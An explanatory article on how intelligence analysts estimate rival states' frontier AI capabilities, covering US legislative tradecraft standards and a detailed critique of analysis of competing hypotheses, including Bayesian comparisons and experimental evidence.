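# Structured analytic techniques for assessing rival states' frontier AI capabilities

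## The estimating problem and the techniques analysts are told to use

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that make an intelligence analyst's reasoning visible and aim to reduce bias in it. In one, the analyst lists every plausible explanation of an event and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In another, the analyst writes down the unstated premises of a judgment and asks how sound each one is. American intelligence agencies teach these methods to new staff, and since the mid-2000s their analysts have worked under rules that encourage similar practices.

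Governments now also ask those analysts how good a rival's artificial intelligence is and what the rival will do with it. For Washington, the rival is nearly always China, and the systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

Analysts have to estimate both a rival's AI capability and what its leaders intend to do with it. Capability includes what the rival's systems can do now and what they could do soon, given its chips, researchers and data. An analyst can test an openly published Chinese model on a thousand programming tasks and count the successes, but this does not show whether a ministry plans to use the model to attack a foreign power grid, or whether the leadership cares far more about factories and hospitals. A serious danger usually requires both capability and intention, and analysts who have good evidence about one are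 often tempted to infer the other from it.

### Puzzles, mysteries and complexities

Gregory Treverton, a political scientist who later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, popularised a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle already has an answer, and the analyst lacks only the fact needed to find it. The number of long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1960 was a puzzle, and analysts eventually solved it with satellite photographs. A mystery has no answer yet because it depends on a choice nobody has made. Treverton and other writers on intelligence later added a third category, complexities, in which many actors keep adjusting to one another and past patterns are not a safe guide to the outcome.

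Questions about foreign AI include puzzles, mysteries and complexities. How many advanced chips a Chinese laboratory owns is a puzzle, because someone inside the company knows the answer. Whether it trained its model on the outputs of a stronger American one, a practice called distillation, is a puzzle for the same reason. Whether the Communist Party's leadership will put state money behind a single national project in 2028 is a mystery, since the leaders may not know yet. The effect of tighter American export controls is a complexity, because Chinese chipmakers respond, third countries buy from both sides, and the American and Chinese governments each read the other's moves as evidence of a race. The estimate can also affect events, because if American officials announce that China is sprinting, American companies have a reason to speed up, and Chinese officials notice.

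Questions about either capability or intention can be puzzles or mysteries. A decision the Politburo made last month is a puzzle, because a spy could in principle report it. The abilities of next year's best model are a mystery, because the model does not exist yet and even its developers can only guess at what it will do. Present capability can also be hard to estimate, because a laboratory may hold back its strongest system and because test scores depend on how hard the testers work to draw out a model's abilities.

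Separating puzzles from mysteries helps an agency see what more effort can achieve. Better collection helps with puzzles. For a mystery, the most an analyst can honestly offer is a range of outcomes, a rough likelihood for each, and a list of signs to watch for. An analyst who treats a mystery as a puzzle will keep looking for a secret plan and may mistake an ambitious speech for one.

### The three families of technique

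*A Tradecraft Primer*, which the CIA published in 2009, is the US government's standard unclassified guide to these methods. It sorts twelve techniques into three groups.

| Family | Aim | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Bring assumptions and gaps in the logic into the open | Key assumptions check; quality of information check (how reliable are the sources?); indicators (observable signs, chosen in advance and reviewed at intervals); analysis of competing hypotheses |
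| Contrarian | Challenge the prevailing view | Devil's advocacy (one analyst argues against the accepted judgment); Team A/Team B (two groups build opposing cases); high-impact/low-probability analysis (how could an unlikely but grave event come about?); "what if?" analysis (suppose the event has happened and work backwards) |
| Imaginative | Open up new perspectives and scenarios | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking (start from broad outside forces and work towards the issue); red team analysis, also known as red hat analysis (reason as the foreign leader would); alternative futures (several worked-out scenarios) |

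The diagnostic methods fit puzzles best. Analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, assumes that one of the listed explanations is true and that evidence can show which one. The imaginative methods suit mysteries, where the analyst has no hidden fact to find and needs to avoid settling on one future too early.

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) name four errors that the techniques mainly target. Confirmation bias is favouring evidence for what one already believes. Anchoring is staying too close to the first important piece of information. Groupthink is a group's unspoken preference for agreement. Mirror-imaging is assuming that a foreign actor sees its interests and choices as the analyst would. For example, an American analyst who has watched Californian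 companies race to build human-level AI might conclude that Beijing must be running the same race.

Their list does not include threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. For example, an official might take one strong test result from a Chinese laboratory and tell Congress that China has caught up. Mirror-imaging is an error of reasoning, but threat inflation can also come from budgets, careers and politics, which a worksheet can do little to correct. Mirror-imaging can also lead to underestimates, as when an analyst wrongly assumes that a Chinese laboratory short of chips will stall because an American one would.

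Much of the case for the techniques rests on what Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two of their best-known advocates, called face validity, the idea that a procedure is worth using if it is designed to counter a known error and seems to do so. Face validity is a reason to try a method but weak evidence that it works, and later experiments on the best-known technique have been mostly discouraging. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, none of the agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis. Many analysts complained that the techniques took too long for work on short deadlines. The advocates replied that time spent early on saves time later, in editing and in getting other offices to agree.

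### How two failures produced a legal standard

The techniques gained official standing because of intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq war of 2003. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that agencies had not shared what they knew and had failed to imagine what terrorists might attempt. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had relied partly on Saddam Hussein's behaviour, inferring from his obstruction of inspectors that Iraq had something to hide.

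Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The act required the Director to have someone check that finished analysis is timely, objective and independent of politics, and to set up a process of alternative analysis. The Director's office spelled out these duties in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Use of the techniques grew over the same years. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency began to train all its new analysts in four of them.

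A Director can rewrite the directive that sets analysts' standards. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would move those standards into statute, where only Congress could change them. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section's purpose in one line, as codifying the directive.

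Section 603 would require analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but it names no technique and leaves the choice to them. Several of its nine tradecraft standards nonetheless resemble diagnostic techniques. Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it proves wrong, which is most of a key assumptions check. They must also identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, which is the starting point of analysis of competing hypotheses, and list indicators that would change the judgment. Other standards cover describing sources, wording probabilities, and telling readers when a judgment departs from earlier ones or when two agencies disagree.

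Most products would also have to include a section explaining their tradecraft, though the bill exempts items under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief. Agency heads would develop metrics for adherence to the standards and use them to evaluate individual analysts. An office could score well on these metrics even if its forecasts kept failing, because this section of the bill doesn't require anyone to check whether past judgments came true.

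### What Washington wants to know about foreign AI

The agencies' most visible public judgment on the subject is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on 18 March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the office gave AI far more prominence than in the two previous editions. It called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as the most capable competitor to the United States. It attributed China's large-scale adoption of AI, at home and abroad, to a big talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also judged that other powers' progress was challenging American economic and security advantages.

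These statements are about rank and inputs. Talent, data and money help a country build strong models but don't measure how strong the models are. "Most capable competitor" gives a rank but not the size of the gap, although researchers outside government publish estimates of it in months. The 2025 edition went further on China's intentions, stating that it had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A claim about a goal needs a different kind of support from a claim about talent or data.

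Congress has begun to ask for more analysis of rivals' advanced AI. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has passed in the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026), *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the relevant provision in the compromise text. It gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study the technologies that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how such systems would affect commanders' control over their own forces. It must also examine adversaries' technological, operational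 and doctrinal paths in advanced AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI, and propose ways to counter it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

The word "any" leaves room for the answer that an adversary is not pursuing AGI at all. Later proposals leave less room for that answer. In March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security bills, sent twenty requests to its allies in the Senate and to the Armed Services Committee. One was to add the implications of China's development of AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. That wording assumes China is developing AGI, which an analyst doing a key assumptions check would question.

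Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina drafted a more detailed proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). It would require the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to run a permanent cell that tracks the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI and advanced military AI. The cell would write classified assessments at least once a year, keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, key people, supply-chain dependencies and "assessed capability timelines", and judge how well American technology controls were working. Its listed duties do not include assessing what Chinese leaders want from the technology.

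Harrigan's amendment also defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The Pentagon would keep its own graded definitions to guide what the agencies collect. DefenseScoop borrowed IBM's definition, which requires an AI to match or exceed human abilities across *any* task. Two analysts with the same evidence about a Chinese model could disagree about whether it is AGI because one used IBM's definition and the other Harrigan's.

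Section 709 of the intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Each assessment would cover the likely end uses, the risk that the technology would be passed on to China or Russia, and the effect on America's lead in frontier AI. Writing a comprehensive analysis for every licence would take a lot of work, and Artner and colleagues warn that structured methods do little good once they turn into box-checking. Under section 708, the intelligence agencies' research arm would study what happens when an adversary's AI systems interact directly with American ones. Under section 707, it would study how the agencies'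 own use of AI might cause accidental escalation. One possible cause listed there is analysis that fails to weigh alternative explanations.

None of the fiscal 2027 wording is settled. The intelligence bill went onto the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026, and the committee filed its report on 5 August, recommending that the Senate pass it. Congress enacted the previous year's intelligence act as a division of the defence act, and may well do the same with this bill. The defence bill is further along. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its text, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee's tracking page for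 the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists no compromise between the two. Harrigan's amendment went to the Rules Committee on 16 June, a step that only requests a vote on the House floor. The letter from With Honor Action is also only a request.

Even if Congress passed all of it, the analytic standards would not reach everyone who estimates foreign AI. Section 603 applies to products that "an element of the intelligence community" publishes. The steering committee is a panel of Pentagon leaders, and the chief digital and AI officer does not run an intelligence agency. Harrigan's cell would both assess the threat and recommend countermeasures and strategies for keeping America ahead. Section 603 forbids intelligence analysts to shape a product to advocate a policy, but the cell would have no such rule unless the Pentagon wrote one.

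## How analysis of competing hypotheses works

The best-known way to meet Section 603's requirement for alternative hypotheses is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst uses a table to rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had developed ACH by the mid-1980s to help analysts spot deception. He published it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

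Analysts usually start with the answer that seems most likely and check whether the reports fit it. Often the reports do fit, and the analysts stop there without noticing that the same reports would fit two or three other answers equally well. To break this habit, Heuer had analysts test each new fact against several explanations on paper, because few people can do that in their heads.

### The eight steps

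In his worked example, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed the headquarters of its intelligence service in 1993. He made up the evidence to illustrate the method.

1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds suggest every possibility they can think of, then cut the list to a workable number, at most about seven. In the example there are three: Iraq will do nothing, it will sponsor minor attacks, or it is planning a major one. The group may drop a hypothesis that evidence contradicts, but it should keep one that merely lacks support.

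2. List the evidence. This includes the analysts' own assumptions about the other country's goals, and also things that are missing. For each hypothesis they ask what they would expect to see if it were true, and why they are not seeing it.

3. Build the matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst takes one row at a time and marks the item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, which is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. A fever tells a doctor that the patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. In the same way, Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation fits all three hypotheses, because he might be lying. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad fit the two retaliation hypotheses better.

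4. Refine the matrix. The analyst deletes rows that do not separate the hypotheses, saving them in a separate list, and rewords, merges or adds hypotheses where the table shows a need.

5. Rank the hypotheses. The analyst now reads down the columns and counts the marks against each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is probably the likeliest.

6. Test how far the ranking depends on a few items. In the example it hangs on one assumption, that Saddam could not bear the loss of face if he did nothing. The analyst asks what would follow if that were wrong, and whether a foreign government could have planted any of the key evidence.

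7. Report on all the hypotheses, with their relative likelihood and the reasons for rejecting the losers. Heuer noted that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves a decision-maker with a sizeable chance of acting on a mistake.

8. Name milestones, meaning future events that would show the judgment going wrong. An analyst who has written them down in advance will find it harder to explain them away later.

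### The tally and Bayes' rule

Heuer let analysts mark the cells however they liked. Later versions use a five-point scale: −2 for evidence highly inconsistent with the hypothesis, −1 for inconsistent, 0 for neutral or not applicable, +1 for consistent and +2 for highly consistent. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings in each column, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.

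Some versions adjust the count for the credibility of each item. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, set out the usual weights. An inconsistent item counts one point against a hypothesis, or 0.7 if its credibility is low and 1.4 if it is high. A highly inconsistent item counts double, so one with low credibility counts as much as an inconsistent item with high credibility.

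For example, an analyst might apply the rule to two hypotheses, A and B, and five items of evidence. The last two columns convert the ratings into probabilities, for reasons explained below.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
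| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Result | ACH score −2 | ACH score −1 | Product 0.066 | Product 0.026 |

The analyst ranks B first because its score of −1 is closer to zero than A's −2. Yet four of the five items fit A very well, and almost the only point in B's favour is that the fifth item contradicts it less.

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief. It needs a base rate for each hypothesis, which is how probable the hypothesis was before this evidence came in, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For two hypotheses it takes a simple form:

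$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The left side is the odds of A against B after the analyst has seen the evidence E. The right side is the odds the analyst started with, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

ACH ratings are not probabilities, so the comparison requires converting them to likelihoods. The conversion in the table is purely illustrative: +2 becomes 0.9, +1 becomes 0.7, 0 becomes 0.5, −1 becomes 0.3 and −2 becomes 0.1. If the five items are independent of one another, the analyst can multiply the likelihoods in each column, and the evidence as a whole is about 2.5 times as likely under A as under B. If A and B are the only possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, A now has a 71% chance of being true. A narrower range of likelihoods, from 0.7 to 0.3, gives nearly the same ratio, 2.4.

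If A instead began with a base rate of 20%, or odds of one to four, multiplying those odds by 2.5 would raise its chance to 38%. B would then be more likely. The ACH ranking is correct here only by luck, because the tally does not include the base rate. A is the more likely hypothesis only if its base rate is above about 29%.

### Where the tally goes wrong, and what its defenders answer

The tally goes wrong in the level case because of the rule that discards supporting evidence. Items 1 to 4 together favour A by about 7.5 to 1 and item 5 favours B by 3 to 1, but the tally uses only item 5. The rule is also at odds with step 4, where an analyst would keep the first four rows because they separate the hypotheses, only to give them no weight at step 5.

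Heuer's reason for the rule was that anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, and people already give such facts too much weight. Evidence that strongly supports A is also often surprising under the rival explanations, so it appears in the matrix as a minus against them and the analyst loses little by ignoring the plus. But the loss is serious when A strongly predicts the evidence and B neither predicts it nor rules it out, as with three of the five items here.

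The result also depends heavily on how severe a contradiction is. If the fifth item had a likelihood of 0.01 under A instead of 0.1, the evidence would favour B by four to one. (It favours B whenever that likelihood is below about 4%.) So Heuer was right that one hard contradiction can outweigh plenty of support for a hypothesis. But a scale that stops at −2 gives the same score to evidence that is awkward for a hypothesis and evidence that is nearly impossible under it, and the analyst needs to know which it is.

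Another problem is that ACH gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with (its base rate), as the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out. The report also warns that including many unlikely hypotheses can make the favourite look strong only because its rivals are weak. Dhami and colleagues add that ACH's ranking will diverge from Bayes' rule when base rates are very unequal.

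Step 2 lets analysts enter background assumptions as evidence, so a base rate could have its own row. This helps a little, but on the illustrative scale the largest difference one row can make is nine to one (0.9 against 0.1), while a hypothesis with a base rate of 1% starts with odds of 99 to one against it. Scoring that hypothesis −2 for being rare would still greatly understate those odds.

This problem is worst for hypotheses about secrecy. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, shortly after American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. In 1995 and 1996 India had done little to hide its preparations for a test, and American pressure had made it cancel. In *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”*, a talk at a conference of the Director of National Intelligence, Heuer (2007) argued that ACH would have led analysts to consider a new hypothesis,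 that India planned to test and would hide the preparations, and that they would have found it very hard to refute.

He was probably right about India, but the same feature makes the method risky. A hypothesis of concealment explains away missing evidence, so hardly anything counts against it, and the tally will rank it high whether or not there is anything to conceal. The 2002 misjudgment of Iraq's weapons rested partly on a suspicion of concealment. Bayes' rule handles the problem better. Missing evidence is about as likely when a government is hiding a programme well as when it has none, so it barely changes the odds, and the estimate depends mostly on the base rate. An analyst who ignores base rates can therefore easily overstate the threat, though leaving concealment off the list of hypotheses risks understating it.

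Another criticism, made by Dhami and colleagues, is that the method supplies no criteria for rating evidence as consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis. "Consistent" could mean that the evidence would be probable if the hypothesis were true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or just that both can be true. These readings can give very different ratings. Suppose a country that plans to attack nearly always puts its forces on alert, but only one alert in twenty leads to an attack. An analyst using the first reading would rate the alert +2 for the hypothesis of attack, while a colleague using the second might rate it −1. The National Research Council committee similarly pointed out that a government may put forces on alert because it intends hostilities or because it hopes to prevent them.

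Heuer has a better answer on this point than his critics usually acknowledge. He suggested that analysts could replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. But he offered this as an optional refinement, and later training used the five-point scale instead.

The British defence ministry's handbook uses Heuer's question but has analysts score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up all the scores, including those for supporting evidence. This doesn't follow Bayes' rule either, because the rule multiplies likelihoods. Evidence that would be nearly impossible if a hypothesis were true should all but eliminate that hypothesis, but the British scheme lowers its total by at most four points.

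A reader annotating a critique of ACH on the website Hypothes.is (2024) suggested that the missing definition of "inconsistent" may do little harm if analysts naturally take the word to mean that the evidence is more likely under the other hypotheses than under the one being tested. That meaning is close to a likelihood ratio, but it is a guess that analysts read the word that way.

The last of these faults is that evidence from a single source can be counted more than once. If the analyst adds a sixth item to the example of A and B, a report rated 0 for A and −1 for B, the two hypotheses tie at −2. If two newspapers then repeat the report and the analyst enters each as a new row, B falls to −4 and A leads by two points, although all three rows come from one source.

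Careless use of Bayes' rule goes wrong in the same way. With equal base rates, the report properly raises A's chance from 71% to 81%, but counting it three times raises it to 92%. Bayes' rule can correct for this if the analyst asks how likely the second report is given the first. A newspaper is about as likely to copy a story whichever hypothesis is true, so the copy adds nothing. But estimating how items depend on one another takes work, and people often assume independence instead, as Dhami and colleagues did when they calculated the correct answer to their own test problem. ACH's arithmetic doesn't correct for copies, so the analyst has to notice them. There are two chances to do so, because the software version that Heuer described in 2007 records the type of source beside each item, and in step 6 the analyst goes back to check the sources of the key evidence.

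### The appeal to Popper

Heuer justified his rule by appealing to the scientific method, writing that scientists proceed by rejecting hypotheses and only tentatively accept those they cannot refute. He did not mention Karl Popper, the philosopher most associated with that view, but his later co-author Randolph Pherson described ACH as the application of Popper's philosophy of science to intelligence. Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan disproves it.

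Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that the method misuses this idea. For Popper, refutation is a deduction. If a theory implies that we must observe something and we do not observe it, the theory is false. An ACH matrix rarely contains evidence that decisive. Most of its minuses mark evidence that would be unlikely but not impossible under a hypothesis. Popper also denied that surviving a test makes a theory probable, whereas in step 5 the analyst concludes that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is the most likely.

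Another mismatch is that "All swans are white" is a universal claim, so one black swan can refute it, while "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is about one country at one time, and few single reports could settle it.

These points seem correct, and they take away the method's philosophical basis. They weaken Heuer's own version less, because he conceded that the scientific method cannot be applied in full to intuitive judgment and claimed only that trying to disprove hypotheses is useful. Bayes' rule supports a modest version of that claim, since a hypothesis that makes some observed fact almost impossible can be all but ruled out, however well it fits the other evidence.

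Niemoczynski also argues, less convincingly, that ACH leads analysts to treat missing evidence as proof of absence, again using India's nuclear tests as his example. On his account, an analyst who sees no seismic or radiation signals would reject the idea that India is testing. But Heuer's chapter uses the Indian case to warn against that inference. He tells analysts to ask, before writing that there is no evidence of something, whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true, and an analyst who skips that question is misusing the procedure.

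Niemoczynski proposes replacing ACH with the Abductive Hypothesis Matrix, named after abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. The analyst rates how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence from 1 to 5 and adds up the ratings. In his invented Indian case, concealed testing scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. His ACH count on the same evidence puts natural activity first, with two items against it and three against each of the others. The example shows that the two methods can disagree, but not which is better, because he chose both the evidence and the ratings. His method uses the supporting evidence that ACH discards, but it accounts for base rates no better than ACH does, and copied reports would inflate its totals too.

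Analysts may also do worse if they start by trying to refute hypotheses. The reader on Hypothes.is recalled small experiments from the 1980s with New Eleusis, a card game in which players must discover a hidden rule. Teams that first looked for confirmation and only later tried to disprove their ideas found the rule faster than teams that used one approach throughout. According to the critique discussed there, efforts to counter confirmation bias could create an equally strong bias towards disconfirming evidence.

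### The matrix as an aid to thinking

Heuer did not offer ACH as a calculation, though much of this criticism treats it as one. He called the count of minuses only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus can't show how much. He also wrote that the matrix "should not dictate the conclusion to you". An analyst who disagrees with the result has presumably left out something important and should add it.

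This answers many of the arithmetical complaints, since a thoughtful analyst can bring in the base rate or discount the copied reports. It also weakens the protection against bias, because someone attached to one hypothesis can keep adding rows until it ranks first again, and the finished table will look as rigorous as any other. The remaining safeguard is that the additions stay visible in the matrix, so a reviewer can see which rows the conclusion rests on and how the analyst rated them.

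Heuer's other main defence of ACH is that it forces analysts to write down alternative hypotheses. In the 2007 talk he admitted that accepting the first answer that fits saves time and usually works. But it does nothing to guard against surprise, and preventing surprise is a main purpose of intelligence agencies. He also reported that people who use ACH commonly come to take the alternatives more seriously and feel less sure of what they thought they knew. Feeling less sure is an improvement only for someone who was overconfident, and experiments on ACH have found little gain in accuracy.

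CIA users told Heuer that they liked the method best for understanding disagreements with other analysts, and that pointing to a cell in the matrix made arguments less personal. But these users had chosen to use the software, and Dhami and colleagues found little empirical evidence that the method benefits groups. This modest use is still plausible, and it does not depend on the tally. Two offices that disagree about why a Chinese laboratory's model suddenly improved could fill in the same matrix separately, compare the results, and find that they differ only in how they rated one report.

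## What experiments found about analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years before anyone tested it on a reasonable number of analysts. Researchers have now published about a dozen experiments, many of them very small. The evidence on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias is mixed. Accuracy matters more to readers of an estimate, and in comparisons from the past dozen years, people using ACH were about as accurate as those not using it, or slightly less so.

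### The small early studies

The earliest result came from Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force, whose paper, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in January 2000, compared ACH with less formal ways of working. He found a significant advantage for ACH, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

Later experiments were less encouraging. Most earlier work on confirmation bias had used abstract puzzles with only a few facts. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, published in 2008 by Lehner, Adelman and two colleagues, was designed to be closer to a real investigation. In the experiment, 24 people received evidence in stages. The early items supported one hypothesis, and later items supported a rival that the early ones had contradicted. The researchers then checked how much people's confidence in their first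 hypothesis affected how they interpreted the later evidence.

ACH reduced this bias among participants who had never worked as analysts. It did not reduce it among those who had, partly because they showed less bias to begin with, and it did not make either group noticeably more willing to switch hypotheses. But the experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, or about six in each. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, warn that both the positive and the null findings may fail to replicate. Some members of the comparison group also already knew ACH and may have used it. An earlier report by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) has the same title as the paper on this experiment, opens with the same words and appears to describe the same experiment, so the two should be counted as one study.

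Also in 2008, Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students who worked together remotely, using a version of ACH built for teams. Every group showed confirmation bias, and groups whose members began with similar beliefs showed more of it. That suggests it is worth putting people who disagree on the same team. The study provides little evidence about ACH's effect, because every group used it.

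A few other small studies also have weak comparisons. Kretz and colleagues tested 27 junior engineers in 2012 and 2013 and found that ACH users did not consistently outperform people using two other techniques, but neither of those techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses. Murukannaiah and colleagues gave 20 students either ACH or ACH with added prompts about the premises of each argument. The students with the prompts searched more completely and stated more of their assumptions, but no group worked without ACH. In 2014 Wheaton reported that people who used no technique were more accurate than several groups with different amounts of ACH support, but gave too little detail to judge the result.

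### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial took place during a regular training course at a British intelligence organisation. Researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts to two groups of 25. One group took the organisation's half-day ACH course and then had to apply all eight steps to a test problem. The other group worked on the problem using any method they liked and took the course afterwards. On average, the analysts were about 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months.

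The team wrote two papers about this one experiment. The first, in 2018, covered the probabilities the analysts gave. The second, by Dhami and colleagues in 2019, covered the written working that led to those probabilities. The two papers therefore count as one study for or against ACH.

The problem is set in an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The Acanda and Conda are hostile, and the other two are friendly. A government has captured a random inhabitant and given him a truth serum, so the analysts can assume he isn't lying. They learn 12 facts about him, for example that he is under 40 and uses social media, and they know how common each trait is in each tribe. Among the Acanda, 10% are under 40 and 75% use social media. The analysts must estimate how likely he is to belong to each tribe.

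If the 12 facts are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the man is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. Dividing each probability by the size of the tribe shows that the facts alone favour the Acanda about as strongly as the Conda. An analyst who neglected base rates, forgetting how small the Acanda are, would give each of those two tribes about a one-in-three chance. That would overstate the threat, putting the chance that the man is hostile at nearly 70% when it is really 54%.

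| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Could the gap easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tribe probabilities added together (they should make 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | Yes |
| Average error per tribe, against the Bayesian answer | 0.26 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Agreement between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Analysts who chose the Conda as likeliest | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | Yes |
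| Analysts who used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | No |
| Agreement between the rated and actual usefulness of the 12 facts (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 | No |

Neither group did well. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 0.33, and only about a third of the analysts in each group picked the most likely tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The researchers thought this poor performance might matter more than the comparison between the groups, since the analysts had every figure they needed.

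Analysts in both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 1, but when they estimated only whether the man was hostile or friendly, the two probabilities added up to almost exactly 1. People are known to assign more probability to the parts of a thing than to the whole. The ACH group's total for the tribes was further from 1, and ACH has no step that would catch the mistake because it never requires analysts to write down a set of probabilities and add them up.

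The gap in accuracy also went against ACH, but a gap that size would turn up by chance about one time in seven if the method made no difference. The plausible range runs from an improvement of 0.02 in the average error to a worsening of 0.11. So the trial does not prove that ACH harms accuracy. It does make a worthwhile gain on this kind of problem very unlikely. Most of the ACH group's error came from setting all four probabilities too high, and when the researchers scaled each analyst's figures to add up to 1, the groups were practically level. (Averaging the answers of a few analysts helped far more than any choice of method.)

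The ACH users' rankings were no better either, even though Heuer designed the method to rank hypotheses and not to put numbers on them. Of the 25 ACH users, 20 ended with at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 others whose rankings the researchers could read. This is probably because the five-point scale reduces detailed percentages to a few marks, so different hypotheses can easily get the same score.

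ACH helped analysts see which facts were informative. Their ratings of usefulness tracked the true values far better than the control group's did, as one would hope from a procedure that makes people compare each item across all the hypotheses. In the control group, analysts who rated the facts well also gave more accurate probabilities, but among the ACH users there was almost no connection between the two. The researchers suggest that working along the rows of the matrix teaches analysts about evidence, but that they then lose the benefit by using the tally to judge a hypothesis. They had not predicted this result and said that someone should try to reproduce it.

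In their written working, 23 of the analysts who used ACH after a short course took account of all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts. Fifteen ACH users tested how much their conclusion depended on a few items, compared with one untrained analyst. The ACH users were more thorough but less consistent. Only one applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring could be checked. Nine ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while there was no such mismatch among the 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning could be compared with their conclusion.

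Part of the trouble is that nobody tells analysts when to score an item −2 rather than −1. Suppose three analysts have the same evidence and agree that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A and three items contradict B more sharply. They all give A a score of −5. The first uses −2 freely, scores B at −6 and prefers A. The second rarely uses −2, scores B at −3 and prefers B. The third gives B two −2s and a −1, which makes a tie.

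Most of the trained analysts also ignored the method's central rule. Only five ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the course had taught them, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Their choice was sound, because counting both sides is closer to Bayes' rule, as the previous section explained. But the trial therefore tested what a half-day course produces rather than ACH as Heuer wrote it. That is arguably the more useful test, since earlier researchers found that US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

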